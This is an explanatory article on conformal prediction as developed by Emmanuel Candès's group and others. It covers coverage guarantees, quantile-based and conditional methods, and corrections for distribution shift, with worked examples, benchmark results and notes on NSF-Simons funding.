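# Distribution-free uncertainty quantification by Emmanuel Candès's group in the NSF-Simons deep learning programme

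## What the coverage guarantee promises and where the work comes from

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for putting error bars on a model's predictions. The user picks a rate, say 90%, and gets a set of answers that contains the true one at that rate, instead of a single answer. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed the method from the late 1990s on. Emmanuel Candès, a mathematician and statistician at Stanford University, has worked with students and co-authors to extend it since about 2019. The method uses only the model's outputs and assumes nothing about how the model works inside, so it works for both linear regression and deep neural networks.

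Many models already produce their own confidence scores. An image classifier, for instance, usually attaches a probability to its answer. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) described these scores in a grant abstract as "frequently inaccurate and uncalibrated". Uncalibrated means that, for example, answers with a score of 90% are not right 90% of the time.

A margin based on the typical size of a model's past errors is too narrow if those errors come from the training data, as Candès (2022) explained in *Conformal Prediction in 2022*, a set of conference slides. Training makes those errors small, so errors on new cases are much larger, and the gap is extreme for neural networks. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019) pointed out in *Conformalized Quantile Regression* that large networks often predict best when they have been trained until their training error is almost zero. A margin computed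 from those errors would also be almost zero.

### Building an interval

A *prediction set* is a set of possible answers given in place of a single prediction. When the answer is a number, the set is usually an interval. In one of Candès's examples, an applicant's college grade average should fall between 3.4 and 3.8. *Coverage* is the probability that the set contains the true answer. The user chooses the *miscoverage level* α, the acceptable share of misses, and the target coverage is 1 − α. For a 90% target, α is 0.1.

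The simplest version of the method, split conformal prediction, gets round the problem of training errors by holding some data back.

1. Split the labelled examples at random into a training set and a *calibration set* of n examples. Fit the model on the training set only.
2. For each calibration example, compute the absolute residual, meaning the distance between the model's prediction and the true answer.
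3. Sort these n residuals and take the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ and the brackets mean "round up". Call it q.
4. For a new case, report the model's prediction plus or minus q.

The absolute residual can be replaced by any other *nonconformity score*, a number that is larger the worse a candidate answer fits the model's prediction. The prediction set is then every candidate answer whose score is at most q, which also works when the answers are categories. A classifier can use minus its estimated probability for each label as the score, and the set is then all labels whose estimated probability is at or above a threshold. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, call the score the single most important decision in using the method. The guarantee holds even for a bad score, but the prediction sets are then large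 and uninformative.

The procedure needs one assumption, *exchangeability*, which means that reordering the data points leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution have this property. So do tickets drawn from a hat without replacement, although those draws are not independent. Angelopoulos and colleagues give another example, in which two variables take the values (0,1) and (1,0) with probability 3/8 each, and (0,0) and (1,1) with probability 1/8 each. Swapping the variables leaves these probabilities unchanged, so they are exchangeable, but they disagree three times out of four, so they are not independent. Exchangeability doesn't require the distribution to be smooth or to have a particular shape, such as a bell curve, which is why statisticians call the method *distribution-free*.

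### Why the guarantee holds

The proof uses the calibration residuals S₁, …, Sₙ and the new case's residual Sₙ₊₁, which cannot be computed yet because the true answer is unknown. The model is fixed after training, so the same formula gives each residual from its own example alone. If the calibration examples and the new case are exchangeable, so are the n + 1 residuals.

Suppose no two residuals are equal, and line up all n + 1 from smallest to largest. Every ordering is equally likely, so the new residual is equally likely to hold any of the n + 1 ranks. The interval contains the true answer exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is at most q, the k-th smallest calibration residual. That happens exactly when the new residual has rank k or lower in the full line-up, and the chance of that is k/(n + 1). Since k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up, and rounding up adds less than one,

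1 − α ≤ P(the interval contains the true answer) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The lower bound is the guaranteed coverage. The upper bound limits how much wider than necessary the intervals can be, and it tightens as the calibration set grows. If some residuals are equal, the lower bound still holds but the upper bound can fail. Romano and colleagues saw this on two datasets of Facebook comment counts, where tied scores made one version of their method cover more often than required.

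The argument holds even if the model is inaccurate, and regardless of how it was trained, as long as the calibration examples were not used in training.

With 19 calibration examples and α = 0.1, (1 − α)(n + 1) is 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the 18th smallest residual is the distance from the prediction to each end of the interval. If that residual is 0.2 grade points and the model predicts a grade average of 3.6, the interval runs from 3.4 to 3.8. If no residuals are tied, the coverage is exactly 18/20, or 90%.

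With 8 calibration examples, the formula gives 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which rounds up to 9, but there is no ninth residual. Setting q to the largest of the 8 residuals would give a coverage of only 8/9, just under 89%, so the only valid choice is q = ∞, which makes the interval the whole number line. The smallest calibration set that yields a finite interval has 9 examples for a 90% target, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%.

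| Calibration examples (n) | Residual that sets the width, α = 0.1 | Exact coverage without ties | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | none (infinite interval) | 100% | – |
| 9 | 9th smallest | 90.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 10th smallest | 90.9% | 99.1% |
| 19 | 18th smallest | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| 100 | 91st smallest | 90.1% | 91.0% |
| 1,000 | 901st smallest | 90.01% | 90.1% |

The row for 10 examples shows why the formula uses n + 1 instead of n. The 90th percentile of ten residuals is the ninth smallest, and using it would give coverage of 9/11, or about 82%.

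### What the probability is an average over

The 90% coverage probability is an average over draws of both the calibration set and the new case. In practice, a user draws one calibration set and keeps it, and the long-run coverage of the q computed from it can be above or below 90%.

With independent draws and no ties, long-run coverage falls below 80% exactly when at least 18 of the 19 calibration residuals come from the lowest 80% of the distribution. A user with 19 calibration examples therefore has about an 8% chance of getting intervals that miss more than a fifth of the time, even though the theorem still holds. A calibration set of that size is rather small for anything but a worked example. With 1,000 examples, long-run coverage is usually within two percentage points of the target.

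Candès's slides include a small demonstration with real data, predicting how a party's vote changed in each county between the 2016 and 2020 US presidential elections. Of 3,076 counties, a random 1,200 served as data for the method and the other 1,876 as test cases. Three runs with linear regression covered 89.6%, 90.2% and 89.9% of the test counties. Three runs with another kind of model covered 89.8%, 89.5% and 88.3%. As one would expect, the results scatter around 90%, with some runs below it. The random split made the counties exchangeable here. On election night, counties do not report in random order, and Candès went on to ask whether eastern counties are representative of the rest.

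The guarantee is also an average over all the cases that may arrive, which is why it is called *marginal coverage*. High coverage on easy cases can offset low coverage on hard ones, so coverage can be 90% overall but much lower in some subgroup.

The guarantee does not limit the width of the intervals, which depends heavily on the quality of the model. Romano and colleagues ran split conformal prediction with three kinds of model on eleven benchmark datasets, with a 90% target and 20 random splits of each dataset. Ridge regression (a linear method), random forests and neural networks all had average coverage between 89.9% and 90.0%. Their average interval lengths were 3.06, 2.24 and 2.16 respectively, on a scale where 1 is the average size of the quantity to predict, so ridge regression's intervals were about 40% longer than those of the neural networks. An interval more than twice as long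 as the typical answer is of little use whatever its coverage, so a user should look at both coverage and length.

### Where the method comes from

This work began outside Stanford. In his slides, Candès presents Vovk and Glenn Shafer as pioneers and credits split conformal prediction to a 2002 paper by Harris Papadopoulos, Kostas Proedrou, Vovk and Gammerman. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the same credit, and name the 2005 book by Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*, as the work that introduced the mathematical framework.

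The older version, *full* conformal prediction, which Candès traces to Gammerman, Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik in 1998, holds no data back. It takes a candidate answer for the new case, adds the case with that answer to the data, refits the model on everything, and keeps the candidate if its residual is not unusually large among all the residuals. The rank argument still works, provided the fitting procedure ignores the order of the examples. But the user must refit the model for every candidate, which for a numerical answer means, in principle, infinitely many fits. Splitting the data reduces accuracy somewhat but needs only one fit, which makes it the practical choice for a large network.

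Jing Lei, Larry Wasserman and colleagues then brought the idea into mainstream statistics, with papers in 2013 and 2014 on distribution-free prediction and a 2018 paper on regression. In his slides, Candès calls Lei and Wasserman "evangelists".

Candès's group started from this guarantee and worked on its weak points. Candès, Yaniv Romano and Evan Patterson developed conformalized quantile regression, which produces intervals whose width varies from case to case. With Rina Foygel Barber, Aaditya Ramdas and Ryan Tibshirani, he developed the jackknife+, which avoids giving up half the data and takes less computation than full conformal prediction. He and Isaac Gibbs developed adaptive conformal inference for data whose distribution drifts over time.

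### Candès's place in the NSF-Simons programme

Part of this work belongs to the NSF-Simons Research Collaborations on the Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep Learning. This programme funded two separate collaborations, which are easy to mix up.

Peter Bartlett of the University of California, Berkeley, directs the Collaboration on the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Learning. René Vidal of Johns Hopkins University directs THEORINET (Transferable, Hierarchical, Expressive, Optimal, Robust, Interpretable NETworks). The Simons Foundation's *NSF-Simons Research Collaborations on the Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep Learning* lists Candès as a principal investigator in THEORINET, the only one from Stanford. Candès is not listed in Bartlett's collaboration, but another Stanford professor, Andrea Montanari, is, which may be one source of the confusion.

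The Swiss university EPFL reported in a news item, *Emmanuel Abbé part of team that wins deep-learning research award*, that the two teams would split $10 million. But NSF announced $10 million for each team over five years, and its figure is probably right because it is a funder.

The difference between the two research agendas fits the teams' membership. Bartlett's team set out to explain why deep learning works, including why training succeeds and why networks that fit noisy data perfectly can still predict well. THEORINET's stated goals include networks with "guaranteed confidence", and conformal prediction is an obvious candidate for achieving that goal.

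Candès gave a talk titled "Recent progress in predictive inference" at the two collaborations' joint annual meeting on 30 September 2021. The abstract, in the Simons Foundation's *2021 Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep Learning Annual Meeting* (2021), opens with the same complaint about inaccurate confidence scores as NSF's grant abstract, in almost the same words. Candès then promised to present two techniques. One calibrates a model to control error measures other than coverage, such as the share of false detections among the objects a model picks out of an image. The other keeps coverage at its target level while the data change, and his examples were the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 period in 2020. The foundation's summary of the talk also mentions the second technique, but otherwise describes the combination of quantile regression with conformal prediction, a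 method that was already two years old.

For the 2021 research on adaptive conformal inference, Candès thanked NSF for grant DMS-2032014 and the Simons Foundation for award 814641, along with other funders including the Office of Naval Research and the Army Research Office. The acknowledgement names no collaboration, but these two grants are very probably Stanford's share of THEORINET. Bartlett's collaboration has different numbers. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin, who work at three different universities, all cite DMS-2031883 and Simons award 814639 in *Deep learning* (2021). THEORINET's NSF numbers vary by institution. Johns Hopkins has DMS-2031985, and Yi Ma's team at Berkeley cites DMS-2031899 in *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026).

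Other funders supported the earlier work. For conformalized quantile regression in 2019, Candès thanked the Office of Naval Research, the Army Research Office, the investment firm Two Sigma and the Simons Foundation, but the Simons money came from a different award called Math + X. The dates also suggest that THEORINET did not fund this work. Duke University lists its own Simons grant for THEORINET as running from September 2020 to August 2026, and both conformalized quantile regression and the jackknife+ were already public when it began.

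## Fitting the interval to the individual case and to subgroups

Split conformal prediction with absolute residuals gives every case an interval of the same width, 2q, but a model's accuracy usually varies from case to case. Next year's medical bills are much easier to predict for a healthy 25-year-old than for an 80-year-old with heart disease, so a single width will be too wide for the first and too narrow for the second. Full conformal prediction doesn't help much, because its widths also barely vary when one extra example has little effect on the fitted model.

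### Conformalized quantile regression

One fix is to estimate how large the model's errors tend to be for cases like the new one, and to divide each residual by that estimate before calibrating. This has limited success because the estimate has to come from the training residuals, which are too small. If a network fits its training data almost perfectly, those residuals are also of very little use for predicting where new errors will be large.

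Romano and colleagues instead trained the model to predict two quantiles of the outcome, usually the 5th and 95th percentiles for a case with the given features. Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett introduced this method, called quantile regression, in 1978. It differs from ordinary regression in its loss function, the "pinball loss". For the 95th percentile, the loss is 0.95 for each unit by which the outcome exceeds the prediction and 0.05 for each unit by which it falls short. The average loss is therefore smallest when the outcome exceeds the prediction 5% of the time.

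The two quantiles form an interval whose width varies from case to case, but nothing guarantees its coverage. Conformalized quantile regression (CQR) adds the guarantee:

1. Fit the lower and upper quantiles on the training set.
2. Give each calibration example the score max(lower − y, y − upper), where y is the true outcome.
3. Take the k-th smallest score, with the same k as in split conformal prediction. Call it Q.
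4. For a new case, report the interval from lower − Q to upper + Q.

The score is the distance by which the outcome missed the interval, and it is negative if the outcome fell inside. For a fitted interval [40, 60], an outcome of 63 scores 3 and an outcome of 50 scores −10. If Q is 2, the interval becomes [38, 62]. If the fitted intervals were too wide, Q is negative and the intervals shrink. The rank argument from the previous section applies unchanged to these scores, so the coverage bounds are the same.

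Romano and colleagues ran all these methods in their tests on eleven datasets, with a target of 90%.

| Method | Length, random forests | Coverage | Length, neural networks | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 2.24 | 89.99% | 2.16 | 89.92% |
| Split conformal, scaled residuals | 1.82 | 89.95% | 1.81 | 89.95% |
| CQR | 1.41 | 90.33% | 1.40 | 90.05% |
| Quantile regression, uncalibrated | 2.23 | 92.62% | 1.49 | 88.51% |

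With neural networks, CQR's intervals were 35% shorter than those of the standard method. They were even slightly shorter than the intervals from uncalibrated networks, which had lower coverage and more training data. One reason is that Romano and colleagues tuned CQR's quantile levels by cross-validation, which was safe because the calibration step corrects any resulting loss of coverage. The uncalibrated networks had to use the 5% and 95% quantiles. Their coverage fell only slightly short, averaging 88.5%, but Romano and colleagues also cite another group's quantile networks, whose coverage ranged from the intended 95% to well below 50% depending on the tuning.

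CQR's correction, Q, is still the same number for every case. A Q of 2 lengthens [40, 60] by a fifth and triples the length of [10, 12]. If the fitted quantiles are badly wrong for one kind of case and fine for the others, Q corrects the average coverage but leaves the error for that kind of case in place.

In 2020, Romano, Matteo Sesia and Candès published a related method for classifiers, adaptive prediction sets, which Agarwal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) describe step by step in *PCS-UQ*. The method sorts the labels from most to least probable according to the model and adds them to the set in that order until their total probability reaches a threshold. To find the threshold, it adds labels in the same way for each calibration example until the true label is included, records the total probability, and takes the calibrated quantile of these totals. With a threshold of 0.9, an image with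 label probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 gets a set of three labels, and an image whose top label has probability 0.93 gets only that label.

### What a 90% average can hide

Adaptive widths tend to help the hard cases, but the theorem still guarantees only marginal coverage. Suppose a clinic's intervals contain the true outcome for 95% of patients in a group that makes up nine tenths of the population, and for 45% of everyone else. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, which satisfies a 90% guarantee.

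Split conformal prediction with a large calibration set can produce almost exactly these two rates on ordinary data, for example when the errors follow a bell curve in both groups but are 3.3 times as large in the small one. Each interval then extends 1.96 units either side of the prediction, where a unit is the standard deviation of the large group's errors. Calibrating the groups separately would change this distance to 1.64 units for the large group and 5.4 for the small one. The average width would rise by only 3%, but the intervals for patients in the small group, which had been far too narrow, would become almost three times as wide.

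Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, use the example of a doctor who tells each patient how far their blood pressure should fall, say by 10 to 15 mmHg. With 95% marginal coverage, the doctor could be wrong about every patient under 25, as long as those patients are no more than 5% of the total. What a patient would want is *conditional coverage*:

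P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for every x,

where X stands for the patient's features, Y for the outcome and C(X) for the prediction set.

### Why nobody can guarantee coverage for every individual

Vovk in 2012, and Lei and Wasserman in 2014, proved that useful intervals with conditional coverage generally require assumptions about the distribution. If a method has conditional coverage for every possible distribution, its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every x, except for feature values that occur with positive probability, such as a blood type.

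If a feature is continuous, the data almost surely contain nobody with exactly the new patient's value. Outcomes at that value could be quite different from those at nearby values, and a method that assumes nothing about the distribution can't rule this out.

Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, point out that the textbook interval for linear regression has exact coverage at every x, but only if the outcome is a linear function of the features plus normally distributed noise with constant variance. They also rederive the impossibility result from classical testing theory. The result applies to every distribution-free method, so replacing conformal prediction with another such method would not avoid it.

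A natural compromise is to require 1 − α coverage in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population, with no guarantee for smaller groups. A simple way to achieve this is to run split conformal prediction at level 1 − αδ. It then misses at most αδ of all cases, so even if every miss falls in one group of share δ, that group's miss rate is at most αδ/δ = α. For 95% coverage in every group of at least a tenth of the population (α = 0.05, δ = 0.1), it is enough to run the method at 99.5%.

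Barber and colleagues proved that no distribution-free method does essentially better in expected interval length. If the errors follow a bell curve with constant spread, a 99.5% interval is 43% longer than a 95% interval, and it is finite only if the calibration set has at least 199 examples. For groups as small as 1%, the required level is 99.95%, which makes the interval 78% longer than a 95% interval and raises the minimum to 1,999 examples. The increase in length is greater when the errors have heavier tails.

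The slides of a talk by Candès (2023), *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, give a simpler but not quite correct version of the result, that coverage in all these groups forces marginal coverage of at least 1 − αδ. A counterexample is a method that randomly returns the whole number line 95% of the time and an empty set otherwise. It has 95% coverage in every group, but its marginal coverage is also only 95%. Its intervals are useless, which is why the theorem in the paper is about length.

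The difficulty comes from requiring the guarantee for *every* group. If the user names a few groups that don't overlap, calibrating separately within each one is enough, given sufficient data in each. Barber and colleagues studied the cases between these two extremes using the VC dimension, roughly the largest number of points that a collection of groups can divide up in every possible way. If this number is more than about twice the dataset size n, they found nothing better than the 1 − αδ solution, at least when the guarantee has to hold for all exchangeable data. If it is far below δn/log²n, useful intervals are possible. For each new case, their procedure uses the largest calibrated residual among the groups that contain it. This can be slow to compute, and the intervals can be very wide when the collection of groups is rich.

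### Choosing the groups in advance

The talk was based on *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (2023), in which Gibbs, Cherian and Candès found a much more practical procedure. The *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* published the paper in 2025, and Candès acknowledged NSF and Simons grants that probably came through THEORINET.

The user first picks a class F of weighting functions on the features. The guarantee is

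E[ f(X) · (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α)) ] = 0 for every f in F,

where 1{…} equals 1 if the set contains the outcome and 0 if it doesn't. If F contains only constants, this is marginal coverage. If F contained every function, it would be full conditional coverage, which is impossible. In between, a function that equals 1 for patients over 65 and 0 for everyone else turns the formula into exact coverage for patients over 65. The groups may overlap, so a user can ask for coverage among women, among the over-65s and among smokers all at once.

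The method replaces the single cutoff q with a cutoff g(x) that depends on the features. Gibbs and colleagues noticed that q itself comes out of a quantile regression on the calibration scores, one with no features and only a constant, provided the regression also includes the new case's score. They kept that trick and added the features back:

1. Take a candidate answer y for the new case and compute its score S.
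2. Fit a quantile regression at level 1 − α to the n calibration scores together with S, choosing g from F.
3. Keep y if S is at most g(x) at the new case.
4. Repeat for the other candidates.

At the minimum of the pinball loss, nudging g in the direction of any f in F cannot lower the loss. Setting that derivative to zero gives

(1/(n + 1)) · Σ f(Xᵢ) · (1{Sᵢ ≤ g(Xᵢ)} − (1 − α)) = 0,

with the sum running over all n + 1 cases. When y is the true answer, the fit treats the new case exactly like the others, so by exchangeability its term has the same expectation as theirs, namely zero. That is the guarantee. The derivation skips over scores that lie exactly on the fitted g, where the loss has a kink. With those included, and with continuously distributed scores, coverage in a group G is at least 1 − α and at most

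1 − α + (number of groups) / ((n + 1) · P(X ∈ G)).

With 1,000 calibration examples and five groups, a group that makes up a tenth of the population has coverage between 90% and 95%. A randomized version of the method brings coverage to exactly 90%.

Christopher Jung and colleagues had already proposed running the quantile regression on the calibration data alone, without the new case. In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues with one coefficient for every 20 data points, that version fell noticeably short of its target, while their own version, which includes the new case, did not. Step 4 doesn't require infinitely many fits. The software only has to find the largest score S that passes, because every smaller score then passes too.

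The main experiment uses Communities and Crime, a dataset for predicting a community's violent crime rate from its demographics. Gibbs and colleagues fitted a linear regression on 650 communities, calibrated on another 650 and tested on 694, with a 90% coverage target and 200 random splits. They also sought 90% coverage when communities were weighted by the Black, White, Hispanic or Asian share of their population. Their method reached 90% in the unweighted average and under all four weightings, while plain split conformal prediction did so only in the unweighted average. Coverage also improved among communities in the top half, top 30% and top 10% for each racial share, although F contained none of these groups.

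For the remaining features, such as age and income, they used a much richer set of functions, F, with a penalty on complexity. Exact coverage is then impossible, but the fitted regression can be used to estimate how far coverage is from the target. The estimates indicated undercoverage in communities with many older residents and overcoverage in rich ones, and they were accurate at the two points checked against test data. A user who sees these estimates can adjust F.

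Conditional calibration added very little width on the crime data. Its intervals were about as long as those of CQR, and shorter than those of split conformal prediction with linear regression. But Gibbs and colleagues also ran a simulation in which no feature was related to the outcome, and the intervals grew longer with every batch of features they added to F, purely from overfitting. The worst coverage error grew too, so it is a bad idea to list every group one can think of. Conditional calibration also combines well with CQR, since the CQR score can be used as the score in step 1.

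### Bin Yu's alternative

Bin Yu, a statistician at Berkeley and a member of Bartlett's collaboration, makes a different criticism, that conformal prediction can be used with any model, however bad. Yu's PCS framework (predictability, computability, stability) makes checking the model part of the method. In PCS-UQ, the version for prediction intervals, Agarwal and colleagues try several learning algorithms and keep the most accurate. They refit it on 1,000 bootstrap samples, which are random draws with replacement from the data. For each example, the 5th and 95th percentiles of the predictions from models fitted without it form a raw interval. They then stretch all the raw intervals by the same factor, chosen so that 90% of them contain the true outcome.

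Stretching widens long intervals more than short ones, whereas adding a constant widens them all by the same amount. If the median prediction is in the middle of the interval, a factor of 1.2 turns [40, 60] into [38, 62], just as a Q of 2 does, but it turns [10, 12] into [9.8, 12.2] instead of [8, 14]. On house prices in Miami, Agarwal and colleagues found that when they replaced the factor with a constant, coverage fell below 90% for houses above 2,850 square feet.

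Across 17 datasets, with coverage always about 90%, PCS-UQ's intervals were on average 10% to 20% shorter than those of split conformal prediction with plain or scaled residuals. They were 5% shorter than those of the jackknife+-after-bootstrap, a conformal method that also uses resampling. PCS-UQ's coverage in subgroups was mostly better too. In the California housing data, for example, all three conformal methods undercovered the high-income areas and PCS-UQ did not. However, PCS-UQ fell slightly short of the target for power plants at high temperatures, where the conformal methods met it.

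These gains probably overstate PCS-UQ's advantage. PCS-UQ could pick a different algorithm for each dataset, whereas each conformal method had to use one throughout, albeit the one that did best on the test data overall. The conformal methods that split the data also trained on only half of it, and the gap narrowed when Agarwal and colleagues raised this to 75%. The most serious omission from the comparison is CQR, the obvious rival, which beat scaled residuals by 23% in the 2019 tests with neural networks. Those tests used mostly different data, so it is still unclear whether CQR would beat PCS-UQ. A 2026 follow-up by Yu and others, CLEAR, combines the two methods.

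PCS-UQ as tested has no coverage theorem either, because it uses the same data to choose the algorithm and to calibrate. Agarwal and colleagues prove coverage for a modified version with a separate calibration set. That version is split conformal prediction with a new score, and its guarantee is again marginal. PCS-UQ's good coverage in subgroups is therefore an experimental finding, whereas Gibbs and colleagues proved subgroup coverage for their method.

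### The dispute over marginal coverage

Nobody in the recent literature disputes the marginal guarantee, only how much it is worth. Cotton (2026), in *Marginally Useful*, attacks the practice of pooling residuals from all cases and using them as the error distribution for each one. Cotton measures the damage by the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability density a forecast gave to the actual outcome. The pooled forecast scores lower than one that uses the true error distribution for each case, and the gap equals the mutual information between the residual and the features. The gap is zero only if errors have the same distribution in every case. Neither more data nor any recalibration that ignores the features reduces it.

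The mathematics is sound, but the criticism is narrow. Someone who only needs a range that holds 90% of the time loses nothing in log score, because they never issued a density. Cotton accepts that the guarantee holds and exempts CQR and other methods that adapt to the features. The paper is therefore best read as a reasonable case against fixed-width intervals, which remain common in practice. Tibshirani and colleagues, arguing from the other side, reach a similar recommendation. They show that, for any given distribution, the most efficient prediction set with guaranteed coverage for exchangeable data is a conformal one, and that its score is the inverse of the outcome's conditional density. To approach that optimum, users have to model how the outcome's distribution depends on the features, which is what Cotton wants them to do.

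Others are still looking for a better target than marginal coverage. Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, argue that most existing relaxations give guarantees that are either approximate or hard to interpret. They treat the miss rate as a function of the features, smooth it, for example over neighbouring cases, and limit its overall size, mainly measured by the root mean square. In the clinic example, the miss rates of 5% and 55% average 10%, but their root mean square is 18%, so a 10% limit on the root mean square would rule those intervals out. Lee and Ren's procedure achieves its target exactly, in finite samples and for any distribution. The guarantee limits how unevenly misses are distributed across patients, but some patients can still have a miss rate above the limit, and the guarantee doesn't identify them.

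## Keeping coverage when the data change

All the guarantees so far require new cases to be exchangeable with the calibration set. In the clinic example, coverage was 95% in the larger group of patients and 45% in the smaller one. If the smaller group grows from a tenth to half of all patients, overall coverage drops from 90% to 70%, even though the intervals are the same and nothing has changed within either group.

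A *distribution shift* is a difference between the distribution of the calibration data and that of the data the method is used on. No method can guarantee coverage if the new cases don't resemble the old ones at all, so the user needs further information, such as how the inputs have changed, which past cases resemble the new one, or how recent predictions turned out.

### When only the inputs change

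At the clinic, the mix of patients changed but the outcomes for a given kind of patient did not. Statisticians call this *covariate shift*. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber, Candès and Ramdas, 2019) corrects for it by giving more weight to calibration examples of the kinds that have become more common.

The weight w(x) is a likelihood ratio: the probability of the features x in the new population divided by their probability in the calibration population. At the clinic it is 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, for the larger group and 0.5/0.1, or 5, for the smaller one. The method, weighted conformal prediction, then works as follows:

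1. Compute the calibration scores as usual.
2. Add up the weights of all n calibration examples and the new case, and give each of these n + 1 cases its share of the total.
3. Place the new case's share at infinity, because its score is unknown.
4. Go up through the scores from the smallest, adding the shares, until the sum reaches 1 − α. The score at that point is the cutoff q.

With equal weights this is split conformal prediction, and the proof is similar. Suppose someone sees all n + 1 cases without knowing which one is new. Under exchangeability, each case is equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, the probability that a case is the new one is proportional to its weight. Coverage in the new population is therefore at least 1 − α if the weights are correct.

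Uneven weights make the cutoff less stable, because a few examples then largely determine it. A common rule of thumb for measuring this is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², with both sums over the calibration examples. If the clinic has 1,000 calibration examples, 900 with weight 0.56 and 100 with weight 5, the effective size is about 360.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from NASA airfoils. In each of 5,000 trials, they fitted a linear regression on a quarter of the data, calibrated on another quarter and tested on the rest, with a target of 90% coverage. Ordinary split conformal prediction covered 90.2% of the test cases. When they resampled the test cases to make some values of two features more common, coverage fell to 82.2%. Weighting by the true ratio raised it to 90.8%. With weighting, coverage varied more from trial to trial than it had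 without the shift, but about as much as with an unweighted calibration set of the same effective size.

In practice the ratio is usually unknown, but a user can estimate it by training a classifier to tell new inputs from calibration inputs. This doesn't require true answers for the new cases. If the classifier gives an input probability p of being new, the estimated weight is p/(1 − p). On the airfoil data, Tibshirani and colleagues got 91.0% coverage with weights from either logistic regression or random forests. This was a rather easy test, with only five features and a shift of exactly the form that logistic regression assumes. The random forests sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite, so the researchers capped the probability at 0.99. Even then, some of the intervals were much longer than those from logistic regression.

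When the weights are wrong, the loss of coverage is at most half their average absolute error, provided they are scaled to average 1. Barber and Tibshirani (2025) credit this bound to Lihua Lei and Candès in *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*. For example, if the weights are off by 0.1 on average, coverage is at least 85% for a 90% target. The user can't compute this loss without knowing the true weights.

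Even correct weights can give useless intervals. Suppose 99 calibration examples have weight 1 each and the new case has weight 12. The new case gets 12/(99 + 12), or 10.8%, of the total weight, and this share is assigned to an infinite score. The finite scores have only the remaining 89.2%, so a 90% interval has to be the whole number line. The effective sample size is still 99 and doesn't reveal the problem, so checking the new cases' weights is useful too.

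Weighting also cannot correct for a change in the relation between inputs and answers. If the clinic adopts a better treatment, for example, new patients will have different outcomes from earlier patients with the same features.

### Images and other high-dimensional inputs

The likelihood ratio is much harder to estimate for images than for five airfoil features. The conditional guarantee of Gibbs, Cherian and Candès doesn't require this estimate, because it holds for every shift whose ratio lies in a class of functions the user picks in advance. *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression* (Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) builds on this idea. Its method also fits a cutoff h(x) that depends on the features, but adds a penalty that pulls a multiple of the cutoff, βh, towards the true ratio r.

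The penalty doesn't require knowing r. Averaged over the old inputs, the squared distance between βh and r is

β² · (average of h² over old inputs) − 2β · (average of h over new inputs) + a constant,

because the average of r·h over the old inputs equals the average of h over the new ones. Both averages are easy to estimate from unlabelled data. At the minimum of the penalized loss, coverage in the new population is close to the target, with an error that shrinks as the data grow, provided the chosen class of functions can approximate r.

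Joshi and colleagues tested the method on microscope images of cells from 51 laboratory experiments, where the task was to identify which of 1,339 genetic treatments the cells had received. Lighting and cell shape vary between experiments. The classifier had been trained on 37 of the experiments, and each of the other 14 served in turn as the new population. Split conformal prediction's coverage was above or below the 90% target by an average of 5.4 percentage points. Weighted conformal prediction with estimated weights reduced this error by only about a quarter, to 4.0 points, while the new method reduced it to 1.6, with sets of similar size.

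All five authors, including Edgar Dobriban and George Pappas, are at the University of Pennsylvania. They acknowledge NSF but not the Simons Foundation, so it is unclear whether THEORINET supported the work.

### When the data drift and nobody has modelled how

Users often suspect that old data are less relevant than recent data but can't say what has changed. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proposed choosing weights between 0 and 1 in advance, based on how closely each past case is expected to resemble the new one. For data that arrive over time, a natural choice is ρ raised to the power of the case's age, with ρ a little below 1. The new case has weight 1, and the cutoff is again a weighted quantile.

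The method makes no assumption about the data, but the guarantee gets weaker as the data get further from exchangeable:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ · dᵢ,

where w̃ᵢ is example i's share of the total weight. The distance dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the residuals changes if example i and the new case trade places. It is a total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and it runs from 0 to 1.

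The proof swaps the new case with an example drawn at random according to the shares. In any list of residuals, those above the weighted cutoff hold at most α of the weight, so without the swap the drawn example would be above the cutoff with probability at most α. Swapping in example i can raise that probability by at most dᵢ. For exchangeable data every dᵢ is 0, so the weights don't lower the guaranteed coverage. Weights from an estimated likelihood ratio don't have this guarantee.

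If the observations are independent and their distribution moves by at most ε per step, the loss of coverage is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.99, a drift of 0.0001 per step lowers coverage by at most 2 points, but a drift of 0.001 could lower it by 20. A smaller ρ reduces the weight of old observations faster, but it also increases the new case's share of the total weight, which is always more than 1 − ρ. With ρ at 0.9 or below, a 90% interval is therefore infinite. After a single abrupt change k steps ago, the loss is at most ρᵏ. For ρ = 0.99, this limit is 37 points after 100 steps and 5 points after 300.

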